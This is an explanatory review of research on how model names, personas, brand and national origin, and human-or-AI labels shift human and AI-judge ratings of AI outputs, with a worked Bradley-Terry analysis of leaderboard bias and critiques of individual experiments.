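# How Model Names and Personas Bias Human Ratings of AI Outputs

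## How people rate AI outputs and how a name can enter the rating

People rate AI outputs to rank systems, decide which to use, and supply data for training new ones. A rating should reflect the output, but it may also reflect what the rater knows or believes about the system that produced it. An identity label is any statement given to a rater about who or what produced an output, such as a model name, a brand, a version number, or the words "AI-generated". The label effect is the change in a rating that the label causes while the output stays the same. If readers give an essay seven out of ten under one company's name and six under another's, the label effect is one point.

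A name's effect on a rating can spread well beyond that rating. Public rankings use preference data, or records of which of two outputs people preferred. Developers also use this data to train reward models, which predict what people would prefer and help train other models. The data doesn't show whether a rater chose an output for its content or for the name attached to it.

### Scores, votes, grades and questionnaires

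The simplest way to collect a rating is to show a person one answer and ask for a number, say from one to five for helpfulness. These numbers are easy to average but hard to compare, since one person may give a four to an answer that another would give a three. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoided absolute scores because it is difficult to hold a large and varied crowd of users to one grading rubric. Instead, users looked at two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. Pairwise votes don't need a common scale, but they don't show whether the winner was good or merely less bad.

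Evaluators use specialists or trained graders with a written rubric when a casual reader would miss mistakes. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment in which people completed tasks with the help of language models, used three human graders to check an AI judge (a language model that scores others' outputs). The graders did not know which model a participant had used or how the experimenters had described it to that participant. The AI judge gave higher average scores than the humans, with 3.85 against 3.52 for work done with OpenAI's GPT models and 3.56 against 3.40 for work done with Anthropic's Claude models. Expert grading also has weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws, and found the ratings too lenient on factual errors.

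In trust questionnaires, participants rate the system rather than any one output. They might rate how competent an assistant seemed, or how much they would rely on it next time. Their answers draw on everything they have heard about the system, so questionnaires are well suited to studying expectation effects, which are changes in ratings or behaviour that come from what a person was led to expect of a system before using it. Some evaluators have also begun to measure what users do. In June 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking site Arena opened a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. If users know which model they are using, the label can bias this behaviour just as it can bias their opinions.

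### One vote in an arena

An arena is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the votes produce a ranking. Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, is among the most widely cited. Arena counted about 4,700 valid votes in its first week. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard was based on more than 9.2 million votes for 427 models.

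To vote, a user opens "Battle" mode and types a prompt. Chiang and colleagues chose not to use preset questions so that they would attract varied ones. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and displays the answers side by side without names. If neither seems better, the user can continue the conversation until one does. The user then votes for a side or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and the names appear only after the vote. Votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote.

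Blinding means hiding from raters which system produced an output. Arena's Battle mode is blinded, while its "Side by Side" mode lets users pick two models by name, and Arena keeps those votes out of the public ranking. Some Battle mode conversations still reveal a model's identity, for instance when a user asks a model who made it and the model answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore discarded conversations that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". In January 2026 Arena began to apply its filters for identity leaks and poor data more consistently, and reported that the rankings barely changed.

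Companies can enter unreleased models in Arena. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each such model has its own anonymous label and stays in testing until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, unless the company withdraws it. If the company later releases the model, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also passes some user feedback to developers to help them build better models, according to its *How It Works*.

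### Three routes by which identity reaches a rater

A name enters a rating most directly through an explicit label, which can appear above the answer, in a file's title, or in the answer itself. Arena's procedure almost completely prevents this.

A model's identity can also affect ratings through a description or persona that the rater encounters before seeing any output. A persona is the character an AI system is presented as having, through a name, picture, title, stated motive or manner of speaking. Advertising, news coverage and an experimenter's introductory remarks work in the same way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, participants received different framings of the model before they used it, and according to the paper's subtitle, user evaluations "reflect expectations more than performance". The effect of such framing is harder to study than that of a label on a finished text,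 because expectations change how people use a system as well as how they judge it. Someone who expects a brilliant assistant may ask harder questions or keep trying for longer, and so receive different answers.

The last way a name can enter a rating is through the text itself. A model's style signature is the set of regularities in wording, length and formatting by which a reader or a program can recognise its work. Using it to name the author of an unlabelled answer is called de-anonymization. Programs do this well. Classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) still told models apart after another model had paraphrased their answers, and *Forty Questions* (2026) identified ten out of ten code-named models from one-word replies. Human voters don't have such classifiers, and how often they recognise a model is a separate empirical question. But a rater who guesses correctly,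 or who is confident in a wrong guess, is no longer effectively blind, since a wrong guess can shift a vote as easily as a right one.

### When a name is legitimate evidence

Some label effects are reasonable, because a model's name can be evidence of its accuracy. Suppose a patient asks two models whether two medicines are safe to take together, and both reply with the same sentence. One model has been right on 95 of the last 100 questions of this kind, the other on 70. The patient cannot check the chemistry, so it is sensible to trust the sentence more when it comes from the first model. People reasonably judge doctors and newspapers by their track records too.

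When a rating is supposed to measure the output alone, the model's name should not affect it. The National Commission on Forensic Science addresses a similar problem in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, which states that examiners should rely solely on information relevant to their task. For example, a fingerprint examiner might learn that the suspect has confessed. The confession is good evidence of guilt, and a jury should hear it. But if it sways the examiner's judgment of a doubtful comparison, the jury hears it twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint evidence. A leaderboard whose voters could see the models' names would have the same defect. Readers consult it to find out whether a model deserves its reputation, but the ratings would partly reflect that reputation.

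Knowing a model's name might help a rater grade a single answer more accurately, because raters often cannot verify accuracy themselves and a model's record of reliability is evidence of it. But when thousands of raters rely on the same reputation, their errors no longer cancel out. A new model with equally good answers then ranks too low, and a famous product line that has deteriorated keeps its rank. Blinding removes some information from each rating so that the combined ratings can serve as independent evidence. Someone who is only deciding which answer to act on doesn't need that independence and should consider the name.

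A label effect does not by itself prove prejudice. Its size has to be compared with how well the name actually predicts the quality of the output, and few rating tasks include that figure.

### The Bradley-Terry model with a label term

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength score. Write s(A) for the strength of model A and s(B) for that of model B. The odds that A wins are the probability that A beats B divided by the probability that B beats A, and the model sets the natural logarithm of those odds equal to the difference in strength:

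log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B)

The probability that A beats B is then 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), which is 50 per cent when their strengths are equal. Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Before December 2023 it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Arena switched because most language models, unlike chess players, do not change in strength between games, and because it has the full vote history and can estimate strengths from all the votes at once.

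The scores still appear on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning, so one unit of natural log-odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Arena adds 1,000 points to every score as part of a rescaling it calls "purely cosmetic".

A label effect enters this formula as one more term. If raters can see the names and A's label is the favoured one,

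log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + b

where b is the strength of the label effect. If B has the favoured label, b is subtracted; under perfect blinding it is zero. Take two equally strong models and let b be 0.2. The odds of A winning are e^0.2, about 1.22 to 1, which is a win rate of 55 per cent. On the Elo scale A appears to lead by 0.2 × 174, or about 35 points.

| Label term b | Win rate between equal models | Apparent lead in Elo points |
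|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 87 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 174 |

Five extra wins in a hundred amount to a lead of 35 points. That would span the top fifteen models on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, where the first model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth 1,493. The value b = 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate, and Arena's voters do not see the names. The example shows only how little favouritism could reorder models that are close in quality. The same b changes fewer results when the models are unequal. If A already wins 88 per cent of the time, b raises that to 90 per cent.

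### Why the text has to stay the same

Ordinary ratings cannot reveal b, however many are collected. If every model has its own label term and each answer always appears under the name of the model that wrote it, the log-odds become (s(A) + b(A)) − (s(B) + b(B)). The votes determine each sum but cannot separate s from b. An excellent model with an obscure name can therefore receive the same ratings as a mediocre model with a prestigious one.

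Statisticians can sometimes separate influences by adding terms to the regression, and *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards, supports this. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for an answer's length and its use of headers, bold type and lists, and found that length mattered most. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The method partly works for length because the same model writes both long and short answers, but no model has several names in the same way. Li and colleagues called even their analysis of length observational. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and they concluded that they needed randomised trials.

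In a 2026 case, a model's identity may have affected votes on Arena. Arena had begun to turn a tenth of its one-to-one chats, where users talk to a model of their choice, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Models from the same organisation as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage, as did whichever answer appeared on the left. Arena added a term for each effect to remove it from the ranking, but this correction does not show why models from the same organisation did better. Users may have recognised the model family, or they may simply like its style, which could be why they chose it. A related model may also continue the conversation more smoothly.

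Subtracting Arena's anonymous results from its Side by Side results does not isolate b, because in the named comparisons users choose the models and may enter different prompts, and the models write new answers.

Researchers can isolate b by holding the text fixed and varying the label. They can show the same answer to two randomly chosen groups under different names, or swap the names on a pair of answers. Strength then cancels out, and any systematic difference in the ratings comes from the label. An effect found this way is measured. The effect in the worked example above is simulated, because the example assumes a value for b and calculates the consequences. An effect is inferred when it is drawn from records in which the text and name changed together, so its reliability depends on how well other explanations can be ruled out.

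Two recent studies changed only the name attached to a text, though they tested AI judges and their results do not carry over to people. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave each judge six copies of a document, identical except for the filename. In a preliminary run with one judge, a filename that credited a language model lowered the score by 0.171 points, with a standard error of 0.050. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight judges rank medical answers, first with the models' names hidden and then with them revealed. Judges favoured their own model's answers by 1.24 rank positions when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced that bias by 0.094. Without the hidden-name rankings, a reader could easily have attributed the judges' preference to the names.

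## Experiments that change the stated model

Experimenters can separate the effect of a model's name from the effect of its quality by giving people one model and telling them it is another. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* is the most detailed experiment of this kind. It measures an expectation effect, because participants used the model themselves instead of judging a fixed text. Fewer experiments measure a label effect in people.

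### One model under several descriptions

The researchers recruited 162 US workers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They used a bottom-, middle- and top-tier model from each of two families: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Within each family, they paired every tier that participants could use with every tier that participants could read about, and assigned nine participants to each of the 18 combinations. "Oversold" participants read about a better model than the one they used, "Undersold" participants read about a worse one, and "Matched" participants read about the one they used.

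The description was a landing page that gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff date. It also showed the model's scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside those of the other models in its family. The reasoning and creativity scores came from LMArena's leaderboards. Because participants saw the name together with these scores, the experiment cannot show the effect of the name alone.

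Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks in the same order. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. The best entry in each task earned a $10 bonus.

The ratings that participants gave before using the model followed the description:

| Rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold | Oversold against Undersold |
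|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | d = 0.43, p = 0.029 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | d = 0.66, p = 0.0009 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.66 means that a randomly chosen Oversold participant rates the model's intelligence higher than a randomly chosen Undersold participant does about 68 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

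Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. Undersold participants rated the model 0.54 points below Matched ones (p = 0.007), while Oversold participants rated it only 0.13 points above them (p = 0.53). The researchers did not correct their p-values for multiple tests. If each is multiplied by six, for the six comparisons between groups on the two scales, the intelligence gap is still clearly significant and the usefulness gap is not significant.

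The paper is also inconsistent about when participants gave these ratings. Most of the text places them after the landing page, but the procedure section places them before it, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. The procedure section is probably wrong, because chance alone would produce an intelligence gap this large only about once in 1,100 experiments.

### What changed once people used the model

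After the three tasks, ratings rose in the Undersold group, fell in the Oversold group, and fell slightly in the Matched group. The researchers conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. They report how much each group's ratings changed, but not the average ratings after use or a test of the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain.

Comparing the groups after use is difficult for another reason. Nobody can undersell a bottom-tier model or oversell a top-tier one in this design, so the groups used different models:

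| Group | Used a bottom-tier model | Used a middle-tier model | Used a top-tier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 people | 18 people | none |
| Matched | 18 people | 18 people | 18 people |
| Undersold | none | 18 people | 36 people |

Undersold participants may have raised their ratings partly because they had better models. The imbalance can also hide an effect of the description. If Oversold participants still gave higher ratings after using weaker models, the description's effect was larger than the raw difference in ratings.

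In one analysis, the researchers held the real tier constant and found that the more the page had oversold a model, the further its ratings fell. They treat this as a dose-response relationship, but it does not show that first impressions last. The same slope would appear if everyone ended up rating the model purely on its merits, because the most inflated initial ratings would fall furthest and the most deflated would rise furthest. Lasting first impressions would appear as differences between the final ratings of people who had used the same model under different descriptions.

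Prompting style also differed, mainly in the acronym task. Oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. Undersold participants wrote fewer, longer messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. Oversold participants also submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording, with a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute these differences to the description. But two thirds of the Oversold group were using a bottom-tier model, and people who keep getting weak jokes may well send short, quick requests for another try. Comparing group averages can't separate these explanations. The acronym task also always came last, so its larger difference could reflect either its open-endedness or the time participants had already spent with the model.

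The quality of the finished work rose with the model's real tier. The researchers had GPT-5 score each submission against a rubric, and each step up in tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step from Undersold through Matched to Oversold raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.276). Those figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from a flattering description but not a modest one.

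The scoring was noisy as well. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with the human raters' average, about the same as the raters correlated with one another. The figure was 0.18 for work done with GPT models, too low to distinguish from no agreement. The picture task could also reveal little about the tiers, because one image generator drew every picture and the models only refined the prompts. Still, the scoring was good enough to detect the real difference between tiers.

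### Whether leaderboard votes measure expectations

The researchers draw a much wider conclusion from these results, that users' evaluations, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their main support is an analysis of how participants' impressions changed between the start and end of the session. The quality of a participant's work did not predict the change on either questionnaire (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). Whether the model had met the participant's expectations predicted the change well (0.47 and 0.50), as did a gain in the participant's confidence in working with the model (0.47 and 0.36).

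How much a rating changes is a poor indicator of what the final rating measures. Someone who expects an excellent model and gets one will accurately rate it highly both before and after using it. Output quality can therefore influence the final rating even if it does not predict the change.

The link with met expectations is also a correlation between two opinions that the same person gave about the same model in one session. The researchers reply, fairly, that the questions differed in scale, timing and subject, but the study did not assign satisfaction at random. The study measured the description's effect on ratings before use, provided the landing page came first, but it inferred that met expectations drive later ratings.

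Arena votes differ from these ratings in a way that matters more. A voter in Battle mode compares two unnamed answers, and whatever the voter expects of AI in general applies to both. If that expectation adds the same amount e to the appeal of each answer, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = (s(A) + e) − (s(B) + e) = s(A) − s(B)

High expectations might still lead a voter to press "both are bad" more often. But they can favour one model only if they apply to one answer and not the other, which requires the voter to recognise the model or believe they do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not test recognition, and it leaves open how much protection anonymity gives when users can identify a model from its output.

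The researchers also did not test rivalry between brands. Participants who read about GPT-5 might have been using GPT-3.5, but never Claude. Leaderboard voters mostly choose between current models that are close in quality, while the landing page described generations that were far apart. The study covered only one session, so it doesn't show whether a weak first impression fades or hardens with longer use. The researchers found no sign that frequent chatbot users were less affected, but they asked only about general familiarity, not about the reputations of the models on the page.

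The evidence applies more directly to ratings that people give when they can see the model's name, such as satisfaction surveys at a company that has just announced a new assistant. The researchers recommend either hiding the model's identity in these cases or asking people what they expect, so that analysts can adjust for those expectations. This adjustment takes little effort, but it works only if people report their expectations before they see any output.

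### Sham AI systems

An expectation effect does not require a working AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a placebo effect in software, where a system helps people only because they expect it to. Participants rearranged letters to form words, and the puzzles did not adapt to anyone. One group was told that they would get no assistance, another that the difficulty would adjust to their errors, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choose suitable puzzles.

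Among the 255 people analysed in the first experiment, those who heard the story about errors expected to do better than the unassisted group and afterwards believed that they had. The effects were small, with r = 0.24 before the task and 0.17 after it, where r is an effect size that runs from 0 to 1. The more impressive story about the webcam had no significant effect before the task (p = 0.086) or after it (p = 0.673).

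In the second experiment, 75 people each completed one round with the supposed webcam AI and one without. This time the webcam story raised expectations, with participants predicting they would solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. Afterwards, they still rated their performance in the supposedly assisted round more favourably (r = 0.45). Their actual performance was nearly the same, at 61.2 per cent of puzzles solved in one round and 60.8 per cent in the other.

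The experiments' results may differ because people vary widely in what they expect of any assistant. That variation can hide an effect when each person rates only one system, but it cancels out when each person compares two. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also used different puzzles. If it is right, studies that show each rater one label will tend to miss effects that would appear when people compare two named models side by side.

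Lowering expectations was harder. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, asked 64 people to identify a letter that flashed on a screen. Half read that an AI system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. The other half read that it had worsened performance and raised stress, and that it was untested and unreliable. Everyone did the task with the imaginary system "active" and again with it "inactive".

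Participants thought the AI helped, regardless of which description they had read. Across estimates made before and after the task, they put their score at 142 correct answers out of 200 with the system active and 130 with it inactive. Their actual performance was also very slightly better with the system active, with responses taking 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and 90.1 per cent correct instead of 89.4. Kosch and colleagues found no such gain with word puzzles, and the gain may depend on how much alertness helps with the task.

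The evidence that the descriptions had no effect is weaker than the paper's title implies. Ratings of the system tended to be lower after the negative description on all the questions about what the AI had done for the participant. Only one difference passed the researchers' threshold, with agreement that the AI made the task easier averaging 3.36 out of 7 after the negative description and 4.19 after the positive one. A sample of 64 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. In addition, 10 participants said they had not believed in the system, and 27 believed in it only partially.

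An online follow-up with 90 people shows what may have gone wrong. Everyone read the negative description, but one group had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. People in the other group expected to get about 20 more answers correct with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer the questions expected only about 3 more, though they were still mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance. So a negative description does lower expectations once people have taken it in. This helps reconcile the result with *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, where everyone had to pass a check on the landing page and the unflattering description had the larger effect on perceived intelligence. That landing page also gave readers a scale of familiar models for comparison, which a warning about an unknown system does not.

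### Expectation cues and star ratings

*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments (N = 1,260) in which a priming statement raised or lowered expectations before a suggestion appeared. Both people and language models rated suggestions of equivalent quality higher when they expected more. Judgments were more distorted when expectations were further from actual performance.

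Sun and colleagues also concluded that people adjusted their evaluations unconsciously, while the models revised theirs in a consistent and traceable way. If so, evaluators could not rely on asking raters whether a name influenced them and would have to compare ratings given under different cues. The experiments support the direction of the expectation effect in people, but they do not provide a value for the label term b in a leaderboard, because the cues described expected quality rather than naming competing products.

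High expectations can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe earlier work in which Michalco and colleagues showed players positive, neutral or negative ratings of a video game before they played it. Positive ratings improved players' opinions of the game when it lived up to them, but worsened their opinions when the game was poor. A prestigious model name could therefore raise ratings of decent answers and lower ratings of answers that plainly fail. A statistical model with a single fixed term for the label would not capture that pattern.

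Star ratings are a common cue of this kind. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 British participants chose between two fictional models, both called GREGALE so that no commercial brand could influence the choice. One had five stars for performance and the other three, but both were actually GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw an energy label that graded the five-star model F and the three-star model B. With the label, 39.3 per cent chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7 per cent without it.

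Among the 173 people who saw the energy label, those who chose three stars were less satisfied afterwards than those who chose five (median 5.33 against 6.00, r = 0.26) and rated quality lower (median 5.00 against 5.33, r = 0.27). The two groups sent similar numbers of prompts, of similar length, but the comparison had little power to detect a difference in behaviour.

Klesel and Messer call the lower ratings a placebo effect, but participants picked their own model, which weakens that reading. People who give up performance to save energy may rate software differently from other people, and they may also have felt that they had made a sacrifice. The stars remain a reasonable explanation, but their effect is inferred. Klesel and Messer could have measured it by assigning the three-star and five-star versions at random.

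### Brand names on identical answers

The most direct test of how model names bias ratings would show people the same answer under a randomly chosen name: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Few, if any, published experiments have done this with human raters. Researchers who compare commercial models usually hide the brand so that it doesn't affect the ratings. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), for example, asked participants to rate texts from four models, labeled only "Model A" to "Model D", and to state what they would pay for them. Hiding the names let the researchers attribute differences in price to the texts instead of to brand reputation, but it also prevented them from measuring how much reputation affects price.

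*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) comes closest to a brand swap. It showed 1,502 US adults written conversations in which a fictional patient asked for medical advice, and randomly attributed the same advice to ChatGPT, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or a human nurse. The study excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source, so inattention to the label cannot explain the results.

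Participants rated the two AI sources almost identically. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice received an average credibility of 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT and 3.13 when it came from the AI nurse (p = 0.68), both below the human nurse's 3.53. The standard errors imply that the true difference in credibility between the two AI sources is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points. By comparison, advice that matched common sense scored 0.34 points higher than accurate advice that went against it. Participants were also about equally willing to say that the patient should follow the advice, at 3.22 for ChatGPT and 3.20 for the AI nurse on a scale from 1 to 4.

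This is good evidence that a specialist title gave no visible advantage over a famous general product in these scenarios, but weaker evidence that brands do not matter. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of medical specialisation, in which case two real label effects cancelled out. Testing the same advice without a label, or under a rival company's name, would have helped to distinguish cancelling effects from no effect. Each participant also saw only one source, and the webcam story had no effect when it was tested that way.

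An average can also hide differences among raters. People who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but their scepticism was not related to their ratings of ChatGPT (r = −0.04). The correlation is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that the label effect depends on who is rating. A study with a different mix of participants could therefore find a difference between the two labels, even though this one did not.

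### Country of origin and political reputation

People may also judge a model by its nationality. *DeepSeek* and *Qwen*, for instance, are Chinese models, and a rater may respond to the country more than to the company. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), participants discussed an issue with a chatbot whose stated nationality varied. The nationality label did not significantly alter how far participants' reported attitudes moved, although the researchers had predicted that people would resist a model from a rival country.

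Before the conversation, participants did place less human-like trust in the model with the Chinese label. The label changed this rating without changing how persuasive the model was. An evaluator who had asked only about trust would have expected the Chinese label to make the model less persuasive.

Trust did predict attitude change in one of the four conditions, where a model labelled Chinese discussed a political topic. Participants who trusted the system's functioning moved towards its position, while those who trusted it in a more human-like way moved less. The researchers suggest that the latter participants saw the chatbot as an agent of a rival country. They arrived at this explanation after their predictions had failed, and a pattern in one condition out of four needs a separate test.

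Explicit claims about a model's politics seem to have more effect than stating only its nationality. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 US participants talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about a mistaken economic belief they held. Portraying ChatGPT as politically biased beforehand made it less persuasive. The product's name stayed the same throughout, so the accusation of bias caused the drop in persuasiveness. If the result carries over to ratings, the label effect of a name will change with news about the company, and an estimate of b from one year may be wrong the next.

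In a preregistered survey experiment by Cheng (2026), signals of a technological threat from abroad significantly reduced positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. A further experiment attributes the same model, with the same performance, to the participant's own country, a rival power or an international open-source project. The open-source label provides a baseline outside both countries, so the design can distinguish a penalty for the rival from a bonus for the home country. A comparison of only two labels cannot separate these effects, nor can a leaderboard on which domestic models happen to do well.

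## Experiments that label a text as human or AI

The least specific identity label marks a text only as human or AI. It matters for evaluation because researchers often compare models with human experts. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators judged 78.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions good or very good, against 22.1 per cent of physicians' answers. The evaluators did not know who wrote each answer. Had they known, part of the gap would have reflected their opinions of chatbots and doctors. Many experiments have measured how the human-or-AI label affects ratings.

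### Swapping the labels on a pair of texts

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paired human texts with AI versions for three tasks: rewording Wikipedia introductions, summarising news articles and arguing for a position. The AI texts were generated in August 2024 by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now several generations old. Crowd workers chose the better text in each pair. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and others saw the labels swapped.

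| Task | Chose the human text, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label term b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

The workers slightly preferred the AI text in every task when the texts had no labels, but they preferred the human text in every task when the texts were correctly labelled. The labels raised the human texts' share of the choices by 15 or 16 percentage points, which Zhu and colleagues report as relative increases of 26 to 35 per cent in the texts' scores.

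When the labels were swapped, workers favoured the AI text, which they believed a person had written, by more than two to one. This shows bias, which true labels alone could not prove because they might have prompted workers to notice real strengths in the human writing.

The swap also makes it possible to calculate b, the label term in the Bradley-Terry formula. True labels add b to the human text's log-odds of winning and swapped labels subtract it, so b is half the difference between the two results. For rewording, the log-odds are 0.61 with true labels and −0.77 with swapped ones, which gives a b of 0.69. Across the three tasks, the label "human" gave a text an advantage of about 115 to 140 Elo points over a text labeled "AI". The gap between two commercial brands could be much smaller.

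This figure may be too high for careful raters, even for the human label. Workers who saw no labels identified the human text only 50 to 57 per cent of the time and split almost evenly on which text was better. People who see little difference between two texts, or who barely read them, may choose by the label. Zhu and colleagues discarded only responses that took less than 20 seconds, while the median worker took three to four minutes.

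Showing both labels together may also strengthen the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb profiles as written by a person or by an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

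### How labels change the way people read

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an eye-tracker to record where readers looked. Forty people without medical training each read 12 health questions with answers from either health professionals or GPT-4o. The answers were labelled as human or AI-generated, sometimes falsely, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 for answers labelled as human and 3.67 for those labelled as AI-generated (p = 0.01). The real author made more difference than the label. GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.85 and the professionals' averaged 3.62.

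Participants looked more often at the label when it named a human author, and more often at the answer when the label named an AI. Sun, Wu and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which readers trust an answer because it is labeled as human, but check the content when the label reassures them less. This explanation is an inference, because gaze data don't show why people look where they do. If it is right, graders who know whether a human or an AI wrote each answer will find more mistakes in AI answers than in human answers with the same number of mistakes.

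In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 US adults to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw every comment with the same label or with no label. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

| Stated author | Logic of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
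|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The human label made participants more lenient towards bad arguments, but comments without fallacies received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. Participants who saw the human label were about as confident in their judgments of bad arguments as those who saw the AI label. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished in 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits the idea that they checked less.

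The no-label and AI-label groups rated the comments similarly, so the difference looks more like a bonus for human authorship than a penalty for AI. Participants may have assumed that unlabelled comments came from an AI, or the introduction to fallacies may have made everyone suspicious until a human label reassured them. Either way, removing the "AI" label from a model's answers does not remove the bias if the experts' names stay on theirs.

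The effect may be a different size in ordinary grading, where far fewer than half of the texts are likely to contain a planted error.

### AI judges given the same labels

Both teams also gave their task to AI judges. Sun, Wu and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight gave an answer higher trust ratings when its label named a human author, and most of the differences were statistically significant. In six open-weight models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect, the label received more attention per token than the answer, especially when it named a human. A meaningless placeholder label received the most attention, so attention does not measure trust. The models' ratings were also less certain under the AI label than under the human label or the placeholder, which suggests that the models responded to the meaning of "AI-generated" and not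 just to the presence of a label.

Nahar and colleagues found almost no such effect in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No two labels produced reliably different ratings of logic after correction for multiple comparisons, and the labels did not change how heavily the judges penalised fallacies. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the disagreement is more likely due to the task than to the choice of models. Whether to trust health advice depends partly on who gives it, but a judge can identify a fallacy from the comment alone. People, however, showed a label effect on both tasks.

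### Medical advice and empathy

In two studies, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*) showed 2,280 people the same four replies to patients, which ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted and a physician had edited. Participants who believed a physician had replied found the advice more empathetic (d = 0.27 in the first study) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than those who believed an AI had. In the second study, they were also more willing to follow it (d ≥ 0.31).

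The label did not change how easy participants found the advice to understand, which readers can judge without knowing the source. The label also did not change how many people saved a link to the supposed service (19.3 per cent with the physician label and 18.5 per cent with the AI label). Saving a link may only show curiosity, so this result does not prove that people would act on the advice equally often under both labels.

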